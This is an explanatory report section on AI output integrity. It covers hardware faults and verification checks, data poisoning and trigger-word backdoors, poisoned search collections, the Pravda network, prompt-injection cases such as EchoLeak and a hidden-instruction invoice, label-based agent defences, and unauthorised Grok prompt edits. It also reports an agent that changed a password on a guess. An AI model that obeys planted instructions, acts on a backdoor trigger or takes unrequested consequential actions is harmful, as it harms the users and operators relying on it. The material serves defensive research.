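The columns of *A* add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying the row (4, 6) by *B* gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, which must equal the column sums of *C*. They do, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If the chip had returned 51 instead of 50, the second sum would be 73.

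Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications and the check takes only *n*², so at *n* = 4,000 the check needs 4,000 times fewer. However, engineers have to allow a small mismatch for rounding, so the check misses errors smaller than that allowance. The method also covers only matrix operations. The first error appeared in a plain matrix multiplication on only four of ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs, although some of the operations where errors first appeared on the other GPUs also contain matrix multiplications.

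Customers usually can't inspect a provider's machines, but they can compare the provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. They put the same questions to both many times and test whether the answers occur with the same frequencies. If the real model gives a certain answer 70% of the time and a substitute gives it 60% of the time, about 350 answers from each are usually enough to detect the difference. If the substitute gives it 69% of the time, they need about 33,000 from each. The test requires a trusted copy, which the public doesn't have for closed models. It also fails if the provider recognises the test questions and sends them to the right model.

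Hardware attestation provides evidence about the machine. A protected area of a chip measures the software loaded into it and signs the measurement with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. The customer's program compares the measurement with the expected one before it sends any data. If the measurement includes the model's weights, a substituted model fails the comparison. According to Forough and colleagues, some GPUs now support attestation, but its overhead for large language models remains an open problem. An agent's tools and external databases may also be outside the protected area. Attestation would not have stopped Anthropic's compiler fault, because faulty software still passes the comparison if it is the software the company meant to install.

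A cryptographic proof of inference is stronger. The provider publishes a short code that commits it to one set of weights, then attaches to each answer a proof that the answer follows from those weights and the customer's input. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the work. Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, which makes it impractical for most everyday use of large models. Forough and colleagues report that encrypted computation, a related family of methods that hides data while a machine processes it, multiplies the computation required by 100 to 10,000.

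Signing an output takes much less computation. The bank uses a secret key to compute a signature from the answer, and the customer's app uses a matching public key to confirm that the bank sent that exact text. Content Credentials, an industry standard for images and other media, similarly attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The signature doesn't show how the signer produced the content, and anyone can strip the record from a file, so a missing record proves little.

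The table compares these checks on four faults in producing or delivering an output, and on a case where the intended model makes up a balance.

| Check | Defective chip | Serving bug | Substituted model | Change in transit | Invented balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat on another machine | Yes | Only if the second machine lacks the bug | Only if the checker has the promised model | No | No |
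| Matrix checksum | In matrix operations | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Statistical comparison | If errors are frequent | If errors are frequent | Usually, with a trusted copy | If changes are frequent | No |
| Hardware attestation | No | Only if the software differs from what was expected | Yes | With a secure connection | No |
| Proof of inference | Yes | If the proof covers the faulty step | Yes | Yes | No |
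| Signature | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The last column is the same in every row because each check either compares the output with what the intended system would produce or confirms who sent it. If that system outputs a made-up figure of £1,240, a second machine running it with the same settings will output the same figure, the proof will verify, and the signature will be genuine. These checks can therefore establish parts of output integrity in the strict sense, but they cannot establish that an answer is true.

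### Corruption when no single answer is right

Silent corruption fits the classical concept of integrity better than any other AI failure. A fault changes the value that the system should have stored or produced. An engineer can show this without knowing whether the value is true, just as a checksum can show that a stored file has changed. However, definitions based on unauthorised change exclude a flipped bit, because it breaks no access rule. Substituted models and skipped lookups fit the concept less well than hardware faults, because someone must first establish what the provider promised.

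Random sampling makes it harder to say what a fault has corrupted. A language model usually calculates a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random, so the same question can produce many different answers, and there may be no single right one.

Suppose the candidates for the next word are "rose", "grew" and "climbed", with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The lost-candidates bug removes "rose", which raises "grew" to 75% and "climbed" to 25%. A customer who reads "grew" can't tell from that one answer whether the probabilities were corrupted, because a healthy system also produces it 30% of the time. Ten independent draws without "rose" would be strong evidence of a fault, because a healthy system would produce that result only about once in 10,000 tries.

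A single answer can still be checked if the provider keeps the right records. Computers usually draw "random" numbers from a formula that starts with a number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same draws. ByteDance's training system uses this to replay its random draws exactly. If the seed, weights, input and order of operations are all fixed, the intended system has exactly one output.

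Requiring an exact match may be too strict when the hardware differs. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* treats training results on AMD and Nvidia chips as equivalent when the measured prediction error differs by less than 0.3%. "The output the intended system produces" therefore has to allow for harmless rounding differences, up to a limit that someone must choose.

The strict sense of integrity still applies under random sampling if it describes how the system produced an answer rather than requiring a particular wording. A faulty server that happens to sample "grew" has still produced an output without integrity, like the intruder's model that happened to report the correct £240. The customer's screen shows the same word either way, so to find such a case the bank would need a record of which model ran, on which machine and with which seed.

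## Data poisoning: changing what a model learns or looks up

In data poisoning, the model processes planted content just as its developer designed it to process any other data. Records of how the model ran can therefore show that an answer came from the intended system, but not that the system learned from sound material.

### Where attackers can plant content

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses text that developers collect mostly from the public web. Suppose an attacker publishes pages in which the made-up word "zorvex" always comes before gibberish. Training on each of these pages adjusts the model's weights so that gibberish becomes slightly more probable after "zorvex". Ordinary pages don't contain the word, so they do little to reverse the adjustment. Security researchers call such a word a trigger. They use the term "backdoor" for the hidden behaviour that the trigger activates.

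Fine-tuning, which is part of post-training, uses a much smaller set of examples, often requests paired with good answers. Poisoning works the same way here, but the data is harder to reach. In *AI Integrity* (2026), a report addressed mainly to the US government, Banerjee and Aarne note that most of this data is private, so an attacker usually needs access to the company. But if a company trains on users' ratings, attackers without that access can coax its chatbot into bad answers and give those answers a thumbs-up.

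Poisoning a searched collection doesn't change the model's weights. The search program typically turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A planted passage must rank near the top and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. The false page in the bank's help collection could open with "How much money do I have in my account?", which brings it close to the customer's question, and then give its false rule about expected deposits.

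### Sabotage and subversion

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything, for example by swapping the labels on its training examples. Others want a targeted error, such as a false claim about one vaccine. A model with a backdoor stays accurate whenever the trigger is absent, as *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so a backdoor is harder to notice than either of these attacks.

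Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks into sabotage, which degrades a model's capabilities, and subversion, which makes the model itself serve the attacker. They place political bias at the mild end of subversion, backdoors in the middle, and secret loyalties at the severe end. A model with a secret loyalty would scheme for the attacker without needing a trigger, an ability they expected only of future models. They consider sabotage fairly easy to detect with ordinary performance tests. That is true of general degradation, but a model that produces gibberish only after the trigger word "zorvex" would pass those tests.

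They also argue that integrity gets less attention than the other two security properties. Outages cost companies revenue, so companies have a financial reason to protect availability, and the RAND Corporation has published a framework for keeping model weights secret. Nobody had published an equivalent for integrity. The lack of a framework is some evidence of neglect, but it shows how little official guidance exists, not how little work has been done, and researchers have studied poisoning intensively.

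The claim also concerns a narrower property than Schneier's. Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", which leaves out fabrication. The word "secret" broadens the definition in another way, because it covers a chief executive who is authorized to change a model and plants a hidden loyalty in it.

### How much poison a training set needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make poisoning impractical for the largest models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary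 text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens (words or word fragments).

The researchers then gave each model ordinary text with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote, or how unpredictable the text was. An increase of more than 50 indicated noticeable gibberish. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't work. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the text that the largest model trained on. Since the required number hardly grew with the training set, a bigger collection of web pages makes the attack easier, because an attacker has more places to plant the same few documents.

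However, gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor that switched a model from English to German. Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent download and run an attacker's program on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request might contain.

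The largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smaller agents did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. A success rate of about 8% per try would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure. Documents that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software update, worked far better than sample conversations, which reached only 3.2% in the largest agent. Such notes are harder to filter out because they look like ordinary technical writing.

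These runs used roughly half a million poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used a rare string of characters as the trigger, in a single training run, the largest agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. The 250-document figure therefore doesn't apply to every kind of backdoor.

A targeted error has no trigger to conceal it, and true statements elsewhere in the data can counteract it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a widely used training set with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, about one million tokens out of 100 billion, increased harmful content by 4.8%.

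### How much poison survives

All of these experiments put the poison directly into the training set. An outsider has to get it there through crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, and then through the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted under someone else's web page would survive the journey. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering:

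0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set would therefore have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation. Advertisements don't work, because their text appears only when a browser runs the page's code, and the usual crawlers don't run it.

Graf and colleagues also tested how such comments affect a model by planting short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When these made up 0.1% of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion weights increased its preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean data, only 2.6 percentage points of the increase remained, and larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

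Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with backdoors becoming stronger in larger models. One possible reason is that clean examples can shift a general preference but rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they don't weaken the backdoor. The form of the text may also matter, since questions and answers resemble the sample conversations that worked poorly for Hu and colleagues.

### Planted documents in a searched collection

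Attacking a retrieval system takes much less poisoned data. In an experiment for *PoisonedRAG* (2024), researchers added five poisoned texts per target question to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Neither paraphrasing nor screening for unnatural text was an adequate defence.

The size of the collection offers little protection because the model sees only the few passages that the search returns. If the search returns five passages, five planted texts can take every place. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only when the results contain more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. If the search returned 20 passages and 12 had the correct answer, five planted ones would normally fail.

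Planted texts tend to repeat the question's wording more densely than normal documents do, so that they rank highly. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses this difference to filter them out before the model writes its answer. A planted document is easier to remove than poisoned training data. Once the bank finds and deletes the false help page, the next customer gets an answer without it.

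### The Pravda network

Sometimes poisoning requires no break-in. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages itself. As Graf and colleagues recount, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical* (2024) that an attacker can legally buy an expired domain on such a list and put new content there. Developers who then download the page get the attacker's content instead of what the list's compilers chose.

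The best-known suspected case of data poisoning through a publisher's own websites is the Pravda network. It consists of about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

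Pravda text has reached at least one major source of training data, Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 articles from the network's main English site in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of the archive, which takes in about two billion items a month. Being in the archive also doesn't guarantee that a model learns the text. When given the first sentence of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, an older Meta model completed the rest almost word for word, but the same method recovered nothing from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

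Audits of chatbots disagree about the network's effect. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the stories 33.55% of the time and declined to respond 18.22% of the time, according to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. Soon afterwards, researchers collected 416 answers from four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found that 5% supported false claims and 8% cited Pravda sites. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

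In this second audit, nearly all the citations appeared in answers to obscure questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers concluded that the cause was data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than grooming. But the two explanations are compatible. Planted texts succeed when they outnumber correct ones in the search results, which is easy in a data void because hardly any correct ones exist. The researchers also accept that someone may create a void deliberately.

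GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested this situation with questions about Kremlin-aligned claims that mainstream media had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claims in 70% of its answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. The questions were chosen to be difficult, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users meet such claims.

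*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) gives a better idea of ordinary use. It analysed 18,263 answers to questions about Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of cases, compared with 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of those hostile citations, and most of the rest came from state media and institutions that operate openly. Exposure to hostile sources did not rise before the vote, so the researchers mainly blamed how assistants search rather than a coordinated campaign.

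These audits mostly show what assistants find when they search, and reveal little about what models learned in training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues studied training directly and found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a public training set matched state-coordinated media. When they trained an open model further on as few as 6,400 such documents, it gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original model. The documents had this effect whether or not anyone had written them for machines to read.

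### Has anyone made an unauthorised change?

In the Pravda case, the publisher wrote on its own sites, the archive chose to copy them, and a developer may have chosen to train on the copies. Nobody changed anything without permission, so there was no integrity failure under the unauthorised-change definition. EU sanctions complicate the question of whether this was lawful, but they don't change the result, because they restrict distribution to the public, not who may add text to a training set. The EU blocked RT and Sputnik in 2022, yet an investigation reported in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) found that most chatbots still give users access to sanctioned Russian outlets.

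Calling the change "improper" instead requires a test of impropriety. The most promising test for the strict sense of output integrity is whether the publisher hides its identity, since US law includes authenticity in integrity. This test would cover a covert network that conceals who is behind its text, but not RT publishing under its own name. Falsity is a less promising test because it turns the question into one about accuracy, which belongs to the broad sense of output integrity. The publisher's purpose is a poor test, because a health agency that writes clear pages in the hope that chatbots will quote them is also trying to influence models.

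Under Biba's model, a developer who trains on an anonymous web page breaks the read rule even if every word on the page is true, because the page has a low integrity level and an AI model that people rely on should have a high one. Clark and Wilson would likewise treat the page as unconstrained data that entered without a certified check. On both accounts, the failure happens when the developer admits the text, not when the publisher posts it. This is the most useful way to apply integrity to the Pravda network, because developers can refuse text whose publication the law generally can't stop.

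The table compares five ways of planting text. Its last column assumes that the developer or compiler recorded a checksum of the data when they selected it.

| Method | Does someone break an access rule? | Is the source what it appears to be? | Would the checksum reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee adds examples to a fine-tuning set | Only if the employee lacks permission | No | Yes, if added after the checksum |
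| Someone buys an expired domain and changes its pages | No | No | Yes |
| Automated accounts post comments on other people's sites | Often the site's own rules | No | No |
| A covert network publishes on its own sites | No | No | No |
| State media publish under their own name | No | Yes | No |

### What provenance, filters, signatures and tests can do

A provenance record shows where each document came from, when it was collected and, ideally, who could write to the page. It can't show whether a page is true, but Graf and colleagues suggest using it to separate comments from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and flag text that appears between one crawl and the next. After an attack, the record can also show which models trained on the poisoned pages.

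Filters have to catch almost every poisoned document. If an attacker gets 5,000 of them into the raw data and a filter removes 95%, 250 remain, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack on fine-tuning data that got past a language model used as the filter, even though the researchers had told the model exactly how the attack worked.

Blocking known sites has limits too. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 answers without the list and 13 with it, but the sample was too small to establish whether the list affected how often it agreed.

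A signed dataset carries a checksum of its contents and a signature from whoever approved it. Checking these reveals whether a page has changed or an employee has slipped in an example since approval. Data poisoned before signing still passes the check, and the signature may even make it seem more trustworthy than it is.

Tests of the finished model are good at finding general degradation and visible bias but poor at finding backdoors. For example, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, while their clean one scored 58.3%. Searching for the trigger by brute force is impractical because a ten-character trigger drawn from a set of 100 characters has 10²⁰ possible forms, which would take about 3,000 years to try at a billion per second. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, since the harmful command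 has to appear eventually, whatever the trigger is.

Clean fine-tuning mostly removed opinions planted by poisoning in Graf and colleagues' experiments, but backdoors survived the clean post-training that Hu and colleagues used. DFRLab's claim that the only fix for poison in a model's weights is to retrain the model from scratch therefore seems too pessimistic for opinions, though it is closer to the truth for backdoors.

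### Why inspecting the weights does not replace a checksum

An attacker with access to a finished model can edit its weights directly instead of poisoning its training data. For *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts into a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, while its performance on other medical tasks remained similar. They confirmed the method on 1,025 false facts. Banerjee and Aarne worry about a cruder attack, replacing the whole model with a poisoned one.

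Checking a model's weights against a signed checksum of the originals reveals both attacks, even if nobody understands what the weights do. Someone who inspects the altered weights without the original sees only billions of plausible numbers. Researchers can detect some poisoned models by examining their weights with a small set of clean data, but a model that passes may still contain a backdoor.

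A checksum cannot reveal poison that entered during training, because the developer computes it from weights that are already poisoned, so it still matches. A bank that installs such a model and verifies the signature knows only that it has the same model as the developer's other customers. To find the backdoor, someone would still have to examine the model or its training data.

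## Manipulated outputs: attacks and unauthorised changes at the time of use

A model with sound training data and verified weights can still give wrong answers because of what it receives during use. An outsider can give it a doctored image or document, and someone inside the company that runs it can change its standing instructions.

### Altered images

Suppose the bank uses an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, to check signatures on photographed cheques. A forger changes the brightness of every pixel by too little for a person to notice, and the classifier accepts the forged signature. NIST's taxonomy calls this an evasion attack.

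A very simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and accepts the signature if the total is above zero. If the forger changes each of *n* pixels by an amount ε, always in the direction that helps, the score rises by

ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

Suppose the photograph has 10,000 pixels, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. The forged signature scores −0.5. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1, so the score becomes 0.5 and the classifier accepts the signature. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.01. Real classifiers are more complicated, but many respond to small changes in roughly this way. Stickers on a road sign make larger changes to fewer pixels.

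The stickers are plainly an improper alteration, since the sign belongs to the road authority. The cheque is a less obvious case, because the forger took the photograph himself and the bank invites customers to send photographs. No earlier, correct version of the file exists, and a checksum would match. But the signature doesn't come from the person it names, so the cheque fails the authenticity part of the US definition of integrity even without the pixel changes, which only keep the bank from noticing.

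### Instructions hidden in data

An attacker can give a language model orders in plain words, as in the invoice with white letters. Databases once had a similar weakness. If a program pasted a customer's text directly into a database command, an attacker could type a command in place of a name. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the customer's text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same solution doesn't work inside a language model because ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from data, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

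In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. An outsider could send an employee an email, and when the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could send confidential material to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. Although the harm would have been a leak, the attack worked by making Copilot treat an outsider's text as a user's request.

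Developers train models to resist such instructions and add filters to detect them, which reduces the number of successful attacks but does not rule them out. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study in which attacks adapted to each of twelve published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a programming agent, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so the model evidently resisted some attacks consistently, though not enough for a bank to rely on it.

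An attack doesn't need to contain an instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, wrote false data that models treated as trusted. In their tests, programming agents ran an attacker's commands because they treated a stranger's comment as the project maintainer's. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the problems. Defences that held ordinary injection to a success rate of 0.7% or less let up to 50% of these attacks through. At the bank, a model might treat the text of a payment reference as a separate deposit of £1,000 and report £1,240.

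### Biba's rule applied to an agent

No developer can guarantee that a model will ignore hidden commands, so several research groups have put the protection in a conventional program around the model. The program uses Biba's low-water-mark policy to track where text came from, instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

The simplest version has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and the context takes the label of the least trusted thing in it. Before the agent does anything consequential, such as making a payment, the program checks that the context is still trusted.

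Suppose the customer with £240 asks the bank's assistant for her balance and tells it to pay her plumber's £60 invoice. The invoice contains hidden instructions for the assistant to add £1,000 to every balance and send £200 to a stranger.

1. The bank's instructions and the customer's request are trusted, so the context starts at T.
2. The assistant looks up the balance. The ledger is trusted, so the context stays at T.
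3. The assistant opens the invoice, which came from outside the bank. The context drops to U.
4. The model obeys the hidden text and requests the £200 payment. The program refuses, because the context is untrusted.
5. The model requests the £60 payment to the plumber. The program refuses that too, or asks the customer to approve it.
6. The model tells the customer that she has £1,240, and the program lets the answer through.

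The method's drawback, shown in step 5, is that the program can't distinguish the payment the customer wanted from the one the attacker wanted, because both requests came from the same untrusted context.

Step 6 follows from a common choice to check tool calls but treat replies to the user as harmless. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) make this choice in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, though they note that designers can check replies as well. For a bank, a false balance is harmful, but blocking every reply after the assistant has read an invoice would make it useless for questions about invoices. It would be better for the program itself to insert the balance from the ledger.

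Labels must also persist when data is saved. If the assistant saves a note that the customer has £1,240 and reads it next week in a new conversation, the note must still be labelled untrusted. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies the low-water-mark rule to an agent's memory by giving each saved item the lowest authority of anything that went into it. Labels must be fine-grained too, because an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen sees the bank's own buttons next to strangers' messages. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that treating the whole screen as untrusted would protect integrity but make the agent useless.

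### FIDES and CaMeL

Two systems from 2025 try to recover some of the lost usefulness by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. Both build on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to use one model that plans and can use tools but doesn't read untrusted text, and another that reads the text but can't use tools.

Microsoft's FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues, stores untrusted material in a named variable. The planning model receives only the name, such as "invoice", so its context remains trusted. It can use an isolated model to find the amount due, which goes into another variable, and then request a payment of that amount. A command hidden in the invoice to pay a stranger never reaches the planning model.

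Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on what a document contains. FIDES can then restrict the isolated model to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an invoice is due this week. A hidden instruction in the document could make that answer wrong, but it couldn't use a single yes or no to pass along an account number. If the planning model needs the full text, it can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted.

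Google DeepMind's CaMeL fixes the plan earlier, before anything untrusted arrives. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how the planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, which a separate interpreter runs. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks those records before each tool call. Because the plan can't change in response to what the documents contain, CaMeL has difficulty with requests such as "do whatever this email asks".

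Researchers tested both systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with attacks planted in the data. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its label checks turned off and none with them on. Narisetty and colleagues report that no attacks of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded against it, and that the models had to process about 2.8 times as much text. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, later ran an adapted version of CaMeL, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on the banking tasks.

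| System and test | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with label checks | Successful attacks with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, banking tasks | 98.8% (ordinary agent) | 52.5% | 0 |
| CaMeL, its designers' figures for all tasks | 84% (ordinary agent) | 77% | 0 |
| CaMeL, all tasks, run for *SecureClaw* | Not measured | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| CaMeL, banking tasks, rerun by Garby and colleagues with GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |

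The tests used different models and software, so their results can't be used to rank the two systems. In both, label checks stopped the attacks, and the loss of usefulness ranged from small to severe. Usefulness fell sharply in banking because many of its tasks involve reading a file and doing what it asks, which the labels are designed to prevent. Some of FIDES's other failures came from model errors, such as confusing variable names. With OpenAI's o1 in place of GPT-4o, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

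The zeros also need careful interpretation. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a real bank would have to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will come from. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that almost all such results come from fixed lists of attacks, and that earlier defences passed tests of this kind before attackers adapted. They tried one type of adaptive attack on Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may use, and Progent held up, but they tested it only on a small model.

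### Successors in 2026

Newer systems mostly try to ask people fewer and better questions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes PRUDENTIA, which extends FIDES in two ways. It gives the planning model the rules so that the model can avoid breaking them, and it lets the user endorse a document, which relabels it as trusted. If an email lists ten errands, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that has to ask before every consequential action.

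Asking people for fewer approvals could also lead them to consider each one more carefully. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that people approve about 93% of the permission requests from its programming tool and pay less attention as the requests add up. The paper's system, FLOWSH, extends labels to the command line, where one short command can start many programs with unpredictable effects. It records which files and websites a command reads, and holds back any changes to files until it has checked them. It has to check messages to other computers before sending them, because they can't be taken back. Compared with a permissive setup that asks about every action it can't show to be safe, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. None of 19 attacks succeeded, even when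 the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote after the injection. This partly answers the worry about fixed lists, since no attacker could have more control over the model than that.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter lost track of some untrusted values. For instance, inserting one into a longer piece of text made it count as trusted. They therefore wrote a small programming language for agents, with machine-checked proofs that labels follow the data everywhere. Their agent, RANDORI, first runs its plan in a simulated world, where a mistake can't contaminate the real context. When it writes the plan, before reading any outside data, it can also declare that it will trust a particular document. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on.

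Across three models, RANDORI resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false bill. A human clerk told to pay whatever a letter asks would also be fooled by a forged letter. Removing the agent's power to endorse documents blocked this attack, but one model's task completion rate then fell from 75% to 62.5%.

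### What a trusted label leaves open

A system of this kind can guarantee that untrusted text will not trigger a consequential action, provided that the labels and rules are correct and nobody has endorsed the text. Garby and colleagues prove this even for a model that the attacker controls completely. This guarantee is the closest thing in AI to integrity in Biba's sense, and no filter or training method offers a comparable one.

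The guarantee limits the agent's actions but doesn't ensure that what it writes is true. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that text in an email can make the isolated model's summary of it false or empty. The summary keeps its untrusted label and can't trigger a payment by itself, but a person who reads it may believe it and make the payment herself. A stricter rule could require the contents of a message to be trusted as well as the decision to send it, but then the agent couldn't send anyone a summary of an outside email.

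A trusted label doesn't make data true. The ledger keeps its label after a fraudster has edited it, and a model that invents a figure of £1,240 in a fully trusted context breaks no rule. Kolluri and colleagues say that these systems don't prevent hallucinations. In one of the FIDES tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Although every label was correct, the agent guessed that a payment was suspicious from the amount alone, without reading what the payment was for, and changed the password.

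Someone also has to assign the first label. Most systems trust whatever the user types, so if the customer pastes the plumber's invoice into the chat instead of attaching it, the system treats the hidden text as her own words. FLOWSH gives everything from a website the same label, so it has to trust or distrust the whole of a site such as GitHub, where millions of people post code.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

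All these systems also trust the operator. Costa and colleagues assume that the operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, are sound. The labels therefore offer no protection against an employee who alters the prompt, because the altered text still has the highest integrity level.

In 2025, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, twice blamed the chatbot's behaviour on unauthorised changes to its prompt. In February, users found that the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had got around its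 review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, sort attackers into outsiders, users and people with access to an agent's internal parts. They consider the internal attacker the most dangerous but the least practical. Their view of practicality is reasonable for someone who must first break in, but an employee who maintains the prompt already has access and can change it with one sentence, which takes less skill than changing a model's weights.

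If xAI's account is right, the Grok changes are integrity failures in the strict sense, because the answers came from instructions the company had not approved. They fit the definition based on improper change better than the one based on unauthorised change, because the company's computers evidently accepted both edits, so the employees had the technical ability to make them but lacked their colleagues' approval. The natural remedy is separation of duties, in which one person writes each change and another puts it into service.

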